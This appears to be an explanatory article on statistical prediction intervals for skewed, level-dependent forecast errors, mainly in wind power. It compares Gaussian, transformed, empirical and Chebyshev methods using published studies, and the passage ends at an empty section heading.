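# Prediction intervals from resampled forecast errors, when errors are skewed and depend on the forecast level

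## Forecast errors, prediction intervals and coverage

A point forecast is a single number, such as 7 megawatts for a wind farm's output at noon tomorrow. A prediction interval shows how far off that forecast may be by giving a range, such as 3 to 12 megawatts, and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. The most common way to compute the interval is with a formula that assumes forecast errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with the same spread above the forecast as below it. Another method calculates the range from the errors of past forecasts, without assuming that their distribution has a particular shape.

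Taking prediction intervals from past forecast errors is most useful when the errors are skewed and their size varies with the forecast level. Wind power forecast errors have both features, and much of the best-documented work is in this field, particularly that of Pierre Pinson and Georges Kariniotakis, who developed a method called adapted resampling for wind farms in the 2000s.

### Ten forecasts and their errors

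A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If the forecast is 33% of a wind farm's capacity (the most it can deliver) and the farm produces 58%, the error is +25 percentage points. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, uses this definition. Some wind power papers instead subtract the outcome from the forecast, so a positive error there means the forecast was too high.

Every forecast also has a lead time, which is how far ahead it is made. With nearly all methods, errors tend to grow with lead time because each further step adds uncertainty. Wind producers who sell on the Scandinavian exchange Nord Pool have to make their offers 13 to 37 hours ahead (Pinson, 2013, *Wind Energy*), so the errors of a one-hour forecast would be a poor guide to the errors of the forecasts they use. Forecasters therefore keep a separate collection of errors for each lead time.

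The table below lists ten fictitious forecasts with a lead time of 24 hours, in percent of capacity. Their levels roughly follow those at Klim, a 21-megawatt wind farm in northern Denmark. *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Møller and colleagues, 2007) sorted the Klim forecasts into ten groups of equal size. Half of those forecasts were below 16% of capacity, so the levels in the table are concentrated at the low end.

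| Forecast | Outcome | Error | 80% interval | Outcome inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 to 16 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 to 18 | yes |
| 6 | 14 | +8 | 0 to 21 | yes |
| 9 | 5 | −4 | 0 to 24 | yes |
| 13 | 10 | −3 | 0 to 28 | yes |
| 18 | 31 | +13 | 3 to 33 | yes |
| 25 | 17 | −8 | 10 to 40 | yes |
| 33 | 58 | +25 | 18 to 48 | no |
| 45 | 20 | −25 | 30 to 60 | no |
| 66 | 63 | −3 | 51 to 81 | yes |

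The errors add up to zero, so on average these forecasts are neither too high nor too low. But seven of the ten outcomes were below the forecast, and the other three were far enough above it to balance them.

### Quantiles and intervals

The bounds of a prediction interval are quantiles. The α quantile of an uncertain quantity Y is the value q for which P(Y < q) = α. If F(x) is the probability that Y is at most x, and F rises without jumps or flat stretches, then q = F⁻¹(α). For example, tomorrow's output has a 10% chance of being below its 10% quantile.

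A single quantile can be useful on its own. A wind producer who has sold a fixed amount of energy for tomorrow pays a penalty for every unit delivered above or below that amount. According to Pinson, a producer who is too small to affect prices and wants the highest average revenue should offer the quantile with proportion s/(s + d), where s is the expected cost of a unit of surplus and d that of a unit of deficit. If a deficit costs three times as much as a surplus, the producer should offer the 25% quantile, which will often be well below the point forecast.

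A prediction interval runs between two quantiles. The difference between their proportions is its nominal coverage, the probability that the forecaster attaches to the interval. Different intervals can have the same nominal coverage, which is 80% both for the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile and for the range from the 5% to the 85% quantile. The usual choice is the central interval, which leaves equal probability outside each end. With nominal coverage 1 − β, its bounds are the quantiles with proportions β/2 and 1 − β/2, so a central 80% interval runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile.

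The choice of nominal coverage depends on taste and purpose. At 90% or more, intervals can be embarrassingly wide, and they depend on the rarest errors, which are the hardest to estimate. At 50%, the outcome is as likely to fall outside the interval as inside it. Pinson and colleagues suggest 75 to 85% as a compromise.

Observed coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. The forecaster in the table used a crude rule, setting the bounds 15 points either side of every forecast, with a floor at zero. Eight of the ten outcomes fell inside, one fell above its interval and one below, so observed coverage matches the nominal 80% and the misses are split evenly between the two ends.

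This comparison requires a record of many forecasts. Pinson and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 1 to 1.6 megawatts and an outcome of 0.9. The outcome fell outside the interval, but half of all outcomes should, so this one case doesn't show whether the coverage is correct. Ten cases are also few. If the true coverage is 80% and the outcomes are independent, exactly eight out of ten will fall inside only about 30% of the time.

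### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A confidence interval looks similar to a prediction interval, but it is for a fixed quantity estimated from a sample, such as the average error of a forecasting method. A prediction interval is for an outcome that has not happened yet and that, as Chatfield points out, can be regarded as random at the time of the forecast.

A confidence interval for the average error narrows as more errors are collected, but the errors themselves stay just as spread out. The ten errors in the table have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the standard error of their average, which measures how uncertain that average is, is 13/√10, or about 4 points. With 1,000 errors of the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, but the next error would be just as likely to be 25 points as before. Someone who mistook the narrow confidence interval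 for the range of tomorrow's output would be badly under-prepared.

Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. Chatfield notes that some textbooks say "confidence interval" for a range around a future value, and early papers on wind power did the same. Pinson and Kariniotakis (2004), in *On-line Assessment of Prediction Risk for Wind Power Production Forecasts*, compute "confidence intervals" for the coming hours' power. They justify their procedure by treating the prediction error as the mean of a distribution, although an operator wants a range for the power itself. Their 2010 paper, *Conditional Prediction Intervals of Wind Power Generation*, uses "prediction intervals" throughout instead. A review of uncertainty forecasts in the power industry by Bessa, Möhrlen and colleagues (2017), *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts*, still includes a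 paragraph warning about the confusion.

### Intervals that miss their own forecast

The point forecast lies in the middle of a central prediction interval if the distribution is symmetric, whatever the nominal coverage, but it may not if the distribution is skewed. Most wind power forecasting methods choose their settings to minimize squared error, and the forecast that does this is the mean of the possible outcomes. A central interval is built around the median, the value with half the probability on each side, which can differ from the mean in a skewed distribution.

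Suppose that tomorrow's output, in percent of capacity, is equally likely to be any of these ten values: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 23 and 40. The point forecast is the mean, 10, and the median lies between 5 and 6. Dropping the two lowest and two highest values leaves a central 60% interval of 3 to 9, which does not contain the point forecast. The central 80% interval runs from 2 to 23 and does contain it, extending 8 points below the forecast and 13 above.

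Pinson and Kariniotakis (2010) plotted a real example from Klim in which the narrower intervals leave out the point forecast at some lead times. They found the gap between mean and median largest where the forecast was very low or very high.

A wind farm has a real chance of producing exactly nothing. If that chance is 25%, the 10% quantile is zero, and no outcome can fall below it. The interval from the 10% to the 90% quantile then contains 90% of outcomes, though its nominal coverage is 80%.

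### How the power curve shapes the errors

The lopsidedness comes largely from the machine. A turbine's power curve gives its output at each wind speed. Klim has 35 turbines of 600 kilowatts, and for this model Pinson describes a curve with four parts:

- Below the cut-in speed of 4 metres per second the turbine produces nothing.
- From there to 16 metres per second, the rated speed, output climbs steeply.
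- Between 16 and 25 metres per second output stays flat at capacity.
- At 25 metres per second, the cut-off speed, the turbine shuts down for safety.

Newer turbines reach capacity at 12 to 15 metres per second, and some keep running up to 34, but the shape is the same.

When a weather forecast puts the wind 2 metres per second too low, the effect on the power forecast depends on the wind speed. If it predicted 1 and the wind blows at 3, the turbine stands still either way and the power forecast is perfect. If it predicted 18 and the wind blows at 20, the turbine runs at capacity either way, and the power forecast is again perfect. But if it predicted 9 and the wind blows at 11, output is well above the forecast. Between standstill and full capacity, the turbine gains on average a twelfth of its capacity for each metre per second, so the error is about 17% of capacity, and more where the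 power curve is steepest. Errors are widest for middling forecasts because the curve is steep there and flat at both ends.

The skew arises at the two bends in the power curve. At a predicted wind of 4 metres per second, slightly stronger wind produces some power and slightly weaker wind leaves output at zero, so the power error can only be upward. At 16 metres per second, stronger wind adds no output and weaker wind reduces it, so the error can only be downward. The limits of zero and full capacity skew the errors in the same directions. A farm with a forecast of 5% of capacity can exceed it by up to 95 percentage points but fall short by no more than 5.

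Data from large regions fit this account. In *An effective method for modeling wind power forecast uncertainty*, Mauch, Apt and colleagues (2013) found that the distribution of errors in US wind forecasts depended strongly on the forecast level. In the paper's day-ahead forecasts for Texas from 2009 and 2010, the errors had a long upward tail when the forecast was 5 to 6% of capacity and a long downward tail when it was 80 to 81%. The average error over all forecasts was only −0.7% of capacity, but outcomes were on average higher than the low forecasts and lower than the high ones.

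That last pattern is bias, which is separate from skew. A forecaster who gave the true mean at every level would have no bias, but the errors would still be skewed, with many small ones on one side of zero and a few large ones on the other. Correcting the bias therefore does not make a symmetric interval correct.

Two other features of real wind farms affect the size of forecast errors. First, a whole farm's output varies at a given wind speed, because turbines shelter one another and the yield changes with wind direction and air density. In hourly records from Klim, a measured wind of 10 metres per second went with anything from 6 to 15 megawatts, so even a perfect wind speed forecast would leave a wide range of possible output at that speed. Second, turbines shut down at the cut-off speed, so a small error in the wind forecast can lead to a forecast of full output when the farm produces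 none. Such shutdowns are rare. The Klim data that Pinson and Kariniotakis used in 2010 cover a little over two years and contain 14 of them, too few to model, so they left the effect out.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all forecasts, and conditional coverage is coverage among forecasts of one kind, such as low ones. When errors change with the forecast level, intervals can have the right marginal coverage but the wrong conditional coverage at almost every level.

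The marginal coverage in the table is 80%, which matches the nominal level. However, the intervals contained all five outcomes for forecasts up to 13%, but only three of five for forecasts of 18% or more. The constant margin of 15 points is too wide when the farm is nearly idle and too narrow when it is on the steep part of the curve. An operator who has to hold reserve power for a windy afternoon therefore gets a nominal 80% interval that contains the outcome only 60% of the time, and the extra coverage on calm days does not make up for this.

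Intervals built from past errors can fail in the same way. Pinson and Kariniotakis describe a spell of calm weather that fills the record with small errors from low forecasts. When the forecast then rises to the middle range, an interval from that record is much too narrow. The remedy is to make the interval depend on the forecast conditions.

Pinson and colleagues require the stated probabilities to hold within each group of forecasts, however the forecasts are grouped. They tested adapted resampling, which takes the forecast level into account, against this standard on close to 15,000 series of forecasts at Klim. Averaged over all quantiles and lead times, the share of outcomes below a quantile differed from the nominal share by about 0.2 percentage points. But among forecasts between 1.48% and 4.49% of capacity, the difference reached 16 percentage points for some quantiles.

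Coverage errors were largest at the low quantiles, which the method placed too close to zero. These quantiles were off by only a small amount in megawatts, but outcomes for low forecasts are packed so tightly just above zero that a small shift in a quantile moves it past a large share of them.

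## Why Gaussian intervals fail for skewed, level-dependent errors

The usual formula for a prediction interval uses only the mean m and standard deviation s of past errors. For a point forecast ŷ, the interval runs from ŷ + m − zs to ŷ + m + zs. The multiplier z comes from the normal, or Gaussian, distribution and is 1.28 for a nominal coverage of 80%, 1.645 for 90% and 2.58 for 99%. If the forecasts have no bias, m is zero and the interval is symmetric around the forecast.

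The ten errors in the table above have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the 90% interval extends 22 points on either side of every forecast. At a forecast of 1% of capacity, it runs from −21% to 23%, although a wind farm's output cannot be negative.

The Gaussian formula gives correct intervals if the errors are normally distributed and have the same spread at every forecast level. If the interval is estimated from past errors, future errors must also resemble past ones. Wind power errors are skewed, so they aren't normally distributed, and their spread depends on the forecast level. These two violations have different consequences, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

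### Skewed errors with a constant spread

One example of a skewed error distribution is an exponential distribution shifted to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No error is below −1, and the probability that an error exceeds x is e^(−(x+1)) for any x above −1. About 63% of the errors are negative and small, and a few are large and positive. A wind farm's forecast errors have roughly this shape when the forecast is low.

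The Gaussian formula puts the 90% interval at −1.645 to +1.645. No error can fall below the lower bound, and an error exceeds the upper bound with probability e^−2.645, or 7.1%, so the interval covers 92.9% of outcomes. The correct central interval leaves 5% on each side and runs from −0.95 to +2.00. It is narrower than the Gaussian one because its lower bound is about 0.70 higher, while its upper bound is only about 0.35 higher.

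| Nominal coverage | Gaussian interval | Errors below it | Errors above it | Actual coverage | Correct central interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.67 | 27.8% | 18.7% | 53.5% | −0.71 to +0.39 |
| 80% | ±1.28 | 0% | 10.2% | 89.8% | −0.89 to +1.30 |
| 90% | ±1.64 | 0% | 7.1% | 92.9% | −0.95 to +2.00 |
| 95% | ±1.96 | 0% | 5.2% | 94.8% | −0.97 to +2.69 |
| 99% | ±2.58 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% | −0.99 to +4.30 |

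The Gaussian intervals are too wide at 80% and too narrow at 99%. At 95%, the coverage happens to be almost exactly right because errors exceed the upper bound twice as often as they should but never fall below the lower one. A forecaster who checked only the coverage of the 95% intervals would miss the problem.

This matters most to someone who depends on one of the bounds. A grid operator preparing for all but the highest 0.5% of outcomes might use the upper end of the 99% interval, but with these errors the outcome is above it 2.8% of the time, more than five times the intended rate.

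### Gaussian errors whose spread depends on the level

Now suppose that the errors are Gaussian at each forecast level but their spread varies. Half of the forecasts are low, with an error standard deviation of 2% of capacity, and half are in the middle range, with an error standard deviation of 10%. Pooling all the errors gives a variance of (2² + 10²)/2 = 52, so the standard deviation is 7.2% and the Gaussian 90% interval is ±11.9 percentage points.

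| Forecast level | Standard deviation | Correct 90% interval | Coverage of the ±11.9 interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | ±3.3 | almost 100% |
| Middle | 10 | ±16.4 | 76% |
| Both | 7.2 (pooled) | | 88% |

As with the constant 15-point margin for the ten forecasts, overall coverage is close to nominal, but coverage at each forecast level is not.

At a forecast of 3%, the interval runs from about −9% to 15%. Cutting it off at zero removes the impossible values but doesn't change the coverage, because no outcome can be negative. The upper end stays at 15%, whereas a standard deviation of 2 would put it at about 6%, so the interval is still more than twice as wide as it should be.

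### What a single collection of errors hides

Wind power forecast errors can be skewed even over a large region, as they were in the Texas forecasts that Mauch, Apt and colleagues studied. If the errors of individual farms were independent, the central limit theorem would support using a single normal distribution for the errors in a large system's total output, because the sum of many independent quantities approaches a normal distribution. But neighbouring farms have the same weather, so their errors are not independent.

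In *Wind Power Forecasting Error Distributions over Multiple Timescales* (2011), Bri-Mathias Hodge and Michael Milligan tested whether wind power forecast errors follow a normal distribution. They calculated the errors of persistence forecasts, which assume that output will stay at its present value, for ten wind plants in the Texas grid. The shape of the error distribution changed significantly with the timescale, and they proposed the Cauchy distribution in place of the normal.

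The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are far heavier. Its 99% interval is 64 times as wide as its 50% interval, compared with about four times for a normal distribution. The two can therefore give very different outer bounds even when both fit the middle of the data. The Cauchy distribution is also flawed here because it gives some probability to errors larger than the farm's whole capacity. A later study, *Distribution of Wind Power Forecast Errors from Operational Systems*, extended the comparison with the normal distribution to the errors of forecasting systems in actual use, for a single plant and for an entire interconnection (a region whose grids operate as one).

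A collection of errors from all forecast levels can have heavy tails because the errors at each level do, or simply because it mixes levels with different spreads. Kurtosis measures the weight of the tails. It is the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 10, every error comes from a normal distribution, but the kurtosis of the whole collection is 5.6. A heavy-tailed curve that fits the collection well would be wrong at both levels.

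Skew can disappear in the same way. Suppose that low and high forecasts are equally common, and that errors follow the shifted exponential distribution at low forecasts and its mirror image at high ones. The pooled errors are symmetric, and an interval of ±1.30 covers 90% of them, with 5% above and 5% below. But all the misses are above the interval at low forecasts and below it at high forecasts, which a histogram of the pooled errors would not show.

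Wind power errors are skewed in opposite directions at the two ends of the forecast range. Even a skewness close to zero, calculated over all forecasts, would therefore not justify a symmetric interval.

### Parametric repairs

A parametric method assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal, and estimates a few numbers that specify one member of it. Such a method can still allow for skew or a changing spread in several ways.

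The forecaster can let the standard deviation vary with the forecast level, either by calculating one for low forecasts and another for medium ones or by fitting a curve across all levels. In the example with two levels, this gives the correct intervals of ±3.3 and ±16.4. But it doesn't correct the shape of the distribution. With a forecast of 3% and a standard deviation of 2, the normal distribution still puts 6.7% of its probability below zero.

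In *Calculation of solar irradiation prediction intervals combining volatility and kernel density estimates*, Trapero (2016) borrowed models of changing variance from finance to forecast solar radiation one hour ahead at a site in Ciudad Real, Spain. He expected the variance to change abruptly as clouds passed. The simplest of these models, exponential smoothing, updates the variance after each error. The new estimate is *a* times the latest squared error plus (1 − *a*) times the old estimate, where *a* is between 0 and 1.

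An exponentially weighted variance estimate adapts to changes over time, which are not quite the same as changes with the forecast level. Suppose the latest squared error gets a weight of 0.1 and a long calm spell has brought the estimated standard deviation down to 2. The forecast then rises to the middle range, where the true standard deviation is 10. After one error of size 10, the estimate is only 3.7, and after ten such errors it is 8.2. The larger errors were predictable from the forecast level, but the estimate increases only after they occur.

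According to Trapero, variance models let the spread of the errors vary but still assume a Gaussian distribution, while histograms and their smoothed versions (kernel density estimates) drop the Gaussian assumption but keep the spread constant. He recommends combining the two approaches when both assumptions fail. In his data, a year of hourly measurements, the best combination reached the desired coverage with a narrower average interval.

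A forecaster can keep the Gaussian distribution but apply it to errors on a transformed scale. For a quantity that cannot fall below zero and has no upper limit, such as a price, the usual choice is the logarithmic error, ln y − ln ŷ, where y is the outcome and ŷ is the forecast. If these errors are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the 90% interval runs from ŷe^(−1.645s) to ŷe^(1.645s). For official US projections of natural gas prices five years ahead, s = 0.608, so a forecast of $4 has an interval of $1.47 to $10.87. This extends about $2.50 below the forecast and almost $7 above it.

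Wind power has a ceiling as well, so the matching transform is the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is output as a share of capacity. If the errors on this scale have a standard deviation of, say, 0.8 at all levels, the 90% intervals are:

- 1.4% to 16.4% for a forecast of 5%
- 21% to 79% for a forecast of 50%
- 83.6% to 98.6% for a forecast of 95%

One number yields intervals that are narrow near the limits, wide in the middle, and skewed in the right directions. But the formula fixes how spread varies with level, so a farm whose errors follow a different pattern will still have wrong intervals at some levels. The transform also treats the point forecast as the median of the possible outcomes, while most wind power forecasts are means.

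The biggest difficulty is the hours with no output, because zero has no logit. Forecasters can replace zero with a small number, but the result depends heavily on the number they choose. At a forecast of 5% of capacity, an outcome of 0.1% lies about 5 standard deviations below the forecast on the logit scale, and an outcome of 0.01% lies about 8 below. With either replacement, a few idle hours would dominate the estimate of the standard deviation.

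The beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, which makes it a natural candidate for output as a share of capacity. Its density is proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1), and the mean and variance determine a and b. For a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4.8%, a is 1 and b is 19. The central 90% interval runs from 0.3% to 14.6%, while a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives −2.8% to 12.8%.

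The beta distribution can represent both the limits on output and the skew of the errors. But the forecaster still needs a variance for each forecast level, and once the mean and variance are set, the tails can't be adjusted separately. If the real tail is longer than the beta tail, the outer bounds will be wrong. The distribution also gives zero probability to an output of exactly zero, even if the farm often produces nothing.

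A censored normal distribution moves all the probability below zero to zero, and all the probability above capacity to full capacity. For a forecast of 3% of capacity and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, this gives a 6.7% chance of no output. Censoring therefore assigns a probability to idle hours, which simply cutting off the interval at zero does not.

The same normal distribution determines both the probability of idling and the upper tail. If the farm stands still in 25% of the hours with a 3% forecast, the standard deviation has to rise from 2 to about 4.4. That moves the 95% quantile from 6.3% to 10.3%, whether or not high outcomes are that common. Censoring also raises the mean. The effect is small when the standard deviation is 2, but with the pooled value of 7.2, a normal distribution centred on 3% has a mean of 4.6% after censoring.

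Forecasters can combine these repairs, for example by censoring a normal distribution whose variance changes with the level. Each addition brings another assumption to check and more parameters to estimate. Pinson and Kariniotakis instead worked directly from past errors. They considered any known family of distributions a weak assumption for wind power, mainly because the power curve is nonlinear.

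### Long-range energy projections, where the Gaussian did well

The best evidence for the simple formula comes from energy forecasting, where there are very few errors to learn from. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Annual Energy Outlook* projects prices, production and consumption over the coming decades. It gives a central projection and a set of scenarios, but no probabilities. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested four ways of adding a distribution to the central projection.

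They collected the outlooks from 1982 to 2016 for 18 quantities, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. There is about one outlook a year, so the record contains 31 errors for projections up to three years ahead and only 19 for those twelve years ahead. They set up the methods on the outlooks up to 2002 and tested them on those from 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009, which gave 11 test cases for projections two years ahead and 5 for nine years ahead.

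For comparison they used the continuous ranked probability score, which is the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, added up over all possible values. A lower score is better, and for a forecast of a single number the score equals the absolute error. They averaged the score over projections two to nine years ahead.

| Distribution | Centre | Spread and shape | Quantities for which it scored best |
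|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | the projection | standard deviation of past errors | 9 |
| Gaussian | the projection | standard deviation of past changes in the quantity | 3 |
| Empirical, centred | the projection | past errors minus their median | 4 |
| Empirical, uncentred | the projection plus the median past error | past errors as they were | 2 |

The Gaussian based on past errors ranked first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities. It also clearly beat the EIA's own scenarios, whose full range contained only 14% of the outcomes. The EIA does not present this range as a prediction interval, but a reader could easily mistake it for one. Kaack and colleagues recommended that the EIA publish the standard deviations of its past errors so that anyone could build a Gaussian interval.

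The margins were small, however. A Gaussian came first for twelve quantities, but it led the runner-up by less than 5%, and for seven of them the runner-up was the other Gaussian. An empirical distribution came first for six quantities and usually led by more, beating the better Gaussian by 2 to 13%, and by more than 6% in five of the six. The Gaussian was still the safer choice overall.

The Gaussian's success also doesn't show that the raw errors were Gaussian. Kaack and colleagues used logarithmic errors for the seven prices among their 18 quantities because the ordinary errors were skewed. Their normality test did not reject the normal distribution for most quantities, but with 19 to 31 errors, such a test can miss a considerable departure. Coal prices were a clear exception. The EIA had projected them too high for a long period and then too low, so the errors formed two separate humps,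 and the centred empirical distribution beat the Gaussian.

### Why two numbers can beat the whole record

With few errors, the tails of an empirical distribution are very uncertain. If a forecaster has 19 past errors and the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, it has a 5% chance of exceeding all the previous ones and a 5% chance of falling below them all. The range from the smallest to the largest past error therefore has 90% coverage, and the past errors alone give no basis for a wider interval. A Gaussian fit uses all 19 errors to estimate one standard deviation, and its formula extends the tails beyond the largest error.

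The Gaussian formula can give a more accurate bound than the empirical quantile even when the errors are far from Gaussian. For the shifted exponential errors, the true 95% quantile is 2.00 and the Gaussian formula gives 1.645 on average, which is 0.35 too low however many errors there are. The empirical quantile has almost no bias, but with n errors its variance is about 19/n, compared with about 5.4/n for the Gaussian bound. The expected squared error is therefore about 0.35² + 5.4/n for the Gaussian bound and 19/n for the empirical quantile. The two are equal at about n = 110, and the Gaussian bound has the smaller error below that. These are large-sample approximations, but they show that the Gaussian bound may be more accurate when only 30 errors are available.

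Kaack and colleagues' results also have an explanation unrelated to tails. The uncentred empirical distribution corrects for past bias by shifting the forecast by the median past error, which would help if the bias persisted. In the EIA's projections it usually didn't, and the shifted forecast was worse than the original for every quantity except coal production and residential energy consumption, the two for which the uncentred distribution scored best. Comparing the Gaussian with the centred empirical distribution, which did better overall than the uncentred one, is a fairer test of the bell shape.

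Kaack and colleagues did not test whether the intervals were right at each level of the projected quantity. They tried giving more weight to past errors that seemed more relevant, such as those from similar situations, but this only sometimes improved on the uncentred empirical distribution. They thought this weighting was more promising for problems with more data.

### A repeat with monthly forecasts

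The EIA also publishes a monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, with forecasts up to two years ahead. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, applied the same four methods to 17 quantities from the *Outlook*. The data came from 245 reports between 2004 and 2024, which contain 4,347 forecasts of the oil price alone.

Over all lead times from 1 to 24 months, the uncentred empirical distribution had the lowest (best) score for 16 of the 17 quantities, tying with a Gaussian on hydropower. Its score was 46% lower than the Gaussian based on past errors for solar capacity and 11% lower for wholesale electricity prices in California. For the oil price, the difference was about 1%. Agovic attributes the advantage to skewed and heavy-tailed errors, particularly in electricity prices, where rare upward spikes make a symmetric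 distribution misleading.

Part of the advantage may come from the test itself. Kaack and colleagues set aside later years for testing, but the method chapter does not. If the same errors were used to build and score the distributions, the empirical distribution would be favoured, because no other distribution can have a lower average score on those errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because reusing the errors would have put the uncentred distribution first for every quantity, and it came first for only 12 at lead times of one to six months.

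The EIA has since adopted a method derived from Kaack and colleagues' paper in a publication that looks back at its own projections.

Wind power forecasters have far more errors to work with than forecasters who publish annual outlooks. A farm with hourly forecasts collects 8,760 errors a year at each lead time. Errors from neighbouring hours tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of independent errors. But if only one in 24 counts as independent, the farm still collects more than the 110 errors of the exponential example in under four months. Collecting that many at each of ten forecast levels would take about three years.

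## Intervals built directly from past forecast errors

A forecaster can avoid assuming a distribution by adding quantiles of past errors to the new forecast. If 5% of past errors were below −8 and 5% were above +13, a forecast of 30 gets a 90% interval of 22 to 43. The interval has the same skew as the errors, and it shifts upwards if past forecasts were usually too low.

W. Williams and M. Goodman published this method in 1971, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

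### The Williams and Goodman procedure

The procedure makes forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date. Suppose a forecaster has 120 months of data and wants intervals for each of the next 12 months.

1. Fit the forecasting model to the first part of the record, say months 1 to 60.
2. Forecast months 61 to 72 and subtract each forecast from the outcome. The error for month 61 goes into the collection for a lead time of one month, the error for month 62 into the collection for two months, and so on.
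3. Add month 61 to the fitting data, refit the model and forecast the 12 months after it.
4. Continue to the end of the record. This yields 60 errors at a lead time of one month and 49 at twelve months.
5. Forecast from month 120. For each lead time, add the quantiles of that lead time's errors to the forecast.

Williams and Goodman applied the procedure to monthly counts of business telephone lines in service. The forecast errors were closer to a gamma distribution (a skewed family that includes the exponential) than to a normal one. Chatfield calls the results promising and supposes that the method was little used because it needed more computing than was available in the early 1970s. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, called the method tedious and knew of no application since 1971.

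The method does not depend on how the forecasts are made, so it also works for forecasts that rest partly on judgment and have no variance formula, such as the US Department of Agriculture's crop price forecasts. Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good (2009), in *Empirical Confidence Intervals for WASDE Forecasts of Corn, Soybean, and Wheat Prices*, used the department's past errors, so they had nothing to refit. The department already published a symmetric range with each forecast but did not give the probability that the price would fall within it. Soybean prices were above the range twice as often as below it for forecasts made before the harvest, and almost three times as often for forecasts made after it.

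Keeping lead times apart leaves few errors for each one. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) uses 1,307 errors of forecasts for German economic growth, spread over 525 different lead times of up to two years. That is about 2.5 errors per lead time, so the paper models the error quantiles as a function of lead time, and each estimate also draws on errors at neighbouring lead times. Pooling all lead times would have been a serious mistake, because the width of the interval depends strongly on lead time. In the paper's example of a forecast made in mid-September, the 80% interval is about ±0.35 percentage points for growth in the current year and ±2 points for the next.

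With few errors, the interval for a longer lead time can also be narrower than the one for a shorter lead time, usually by chance. When this happens, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, average the two intervals and use the result for both lead times.

### Why the errors must come from outside the fitting sample

The procedure uses out-of-sample errors, which are errors on outcomes that were not used to fit the model. Residuals, the differences between a fitted model and the data used to fit it, are much easier to get, but they are too small because the parameters are chosen to make them small.

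Suppose a forecaster fits a linear model with p parameters to m observations, and the true errors have variance σ². The residuals have an average variance of σ²(1 − p/m), while the errors of new forecasts under similar conditions have a variance of about σ²(1 + p/m). With 4 parameters and 20 observations, the two variances are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ², and a normal 90% interval based on the residuals covers only about 82% of new outcomes.

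Real forecasts often do worse, because the forecaster also chooses the model for how well it fits and because the series may change afterwards. Chatfield gives an example in which the standard deviation of neural networks' out-of-sample errors was about twice that of their residuals, and the ratio was larger for the more complicated networks. At a ratio of two, a normal 90% interval covers 59% of outcomes.

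Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, examined this with the 1,001 time series of the M-competition, a forecasting contest. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal share during fitting, but much higher during forecasting for the great majority of series, lead times and methods. Gardner cites related work by two of the same authors, Lusk and Belhadjali, on 111 of the series. Their 95% intervals from ARMA models, which forecast a series from its own past values and past errors, contained only about 80% of later outcomes. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors*, compared fitting errors with forecasting errors directly and also found quite large differences.

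Gardner's own results on all 1,001 series show how the shortfall varies with lead time, which is counted in years, quarters or months depending on the series. He calculated the standard deviation of the residuals separately for each lead time, then formed one set of intervals with the normal multiplier and another with a much larger multiplier from Chebyshev's inequality.

| Lead time | Normal, 90% nominal | Chebyshev, 90% nominal | Normal, 95% nominal | Chebyshev, 95% nominal |
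|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1% | 96.2% | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| 6 | 66.3% | 88.0% | 71.8% | 93.3% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 92.9% | 77.2% | 97.7% |
| 18 | 70.2% | 89.3% | 74.4% | 95.5% |
| All | 72.7% | 91.8% | 78.2% | 96.4% |

Over all lead times, 21.8% of outcomes fell outside the normal 95% intervals, more than four times the nominal 5%.

### Gardner's Chebyshev bounds

Under Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a value k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k² for any distribution with a finite variance. To leave out no more than 10% of values, the forecaster needs k = √10 ≈ 3.16, and for 5%, k = √20 ≈ 4.47. The corresponding normal multipliers are 1.645 and 1.96, so Gardner's intervals are 1.9 times as wide as the normal ones at 90% and 2.3 times as wide at 95%.

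The bound is very loose for most distributions, but coverage was close to nominal because the residuals underestimated the spread of the forecast errors and the inequality gave too large a multiplier. Gardner acknowledged that the extra width worked because it made up for larger errors after the fitting period, and that it was not guaranteed to do so in other data. With fewer than 20 fitted observations, his 90% intervals covered only 72% of outcomes.

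In one quarterly series, the trend changed drastically just after the fitting period. All eight later outcomes were inside the Chebyshev interval, and only three were inside the normal one. In ordinary times, however, the Chebyshev interval is wider than it needs to be. The ten wind power errors in the first table have a standard deviation of about 13 points, which gives a Chebyshev 90% interval of ±41 points. At a forecast of 33% of capacity, it runs from −8% to 74%.

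Out-of-sample errors do not understate the spread of forecast errors, so the interval does not need extra width to compensate. On the shifted exponential errors of the previous section, the interval of ±3.16 standard deviations would cover 98.4% of outcomes instead of 90%. It avoids assuming a normal distribution, but because it is symmetric, it does not account for skew.

### How much coverage a number of errors can give

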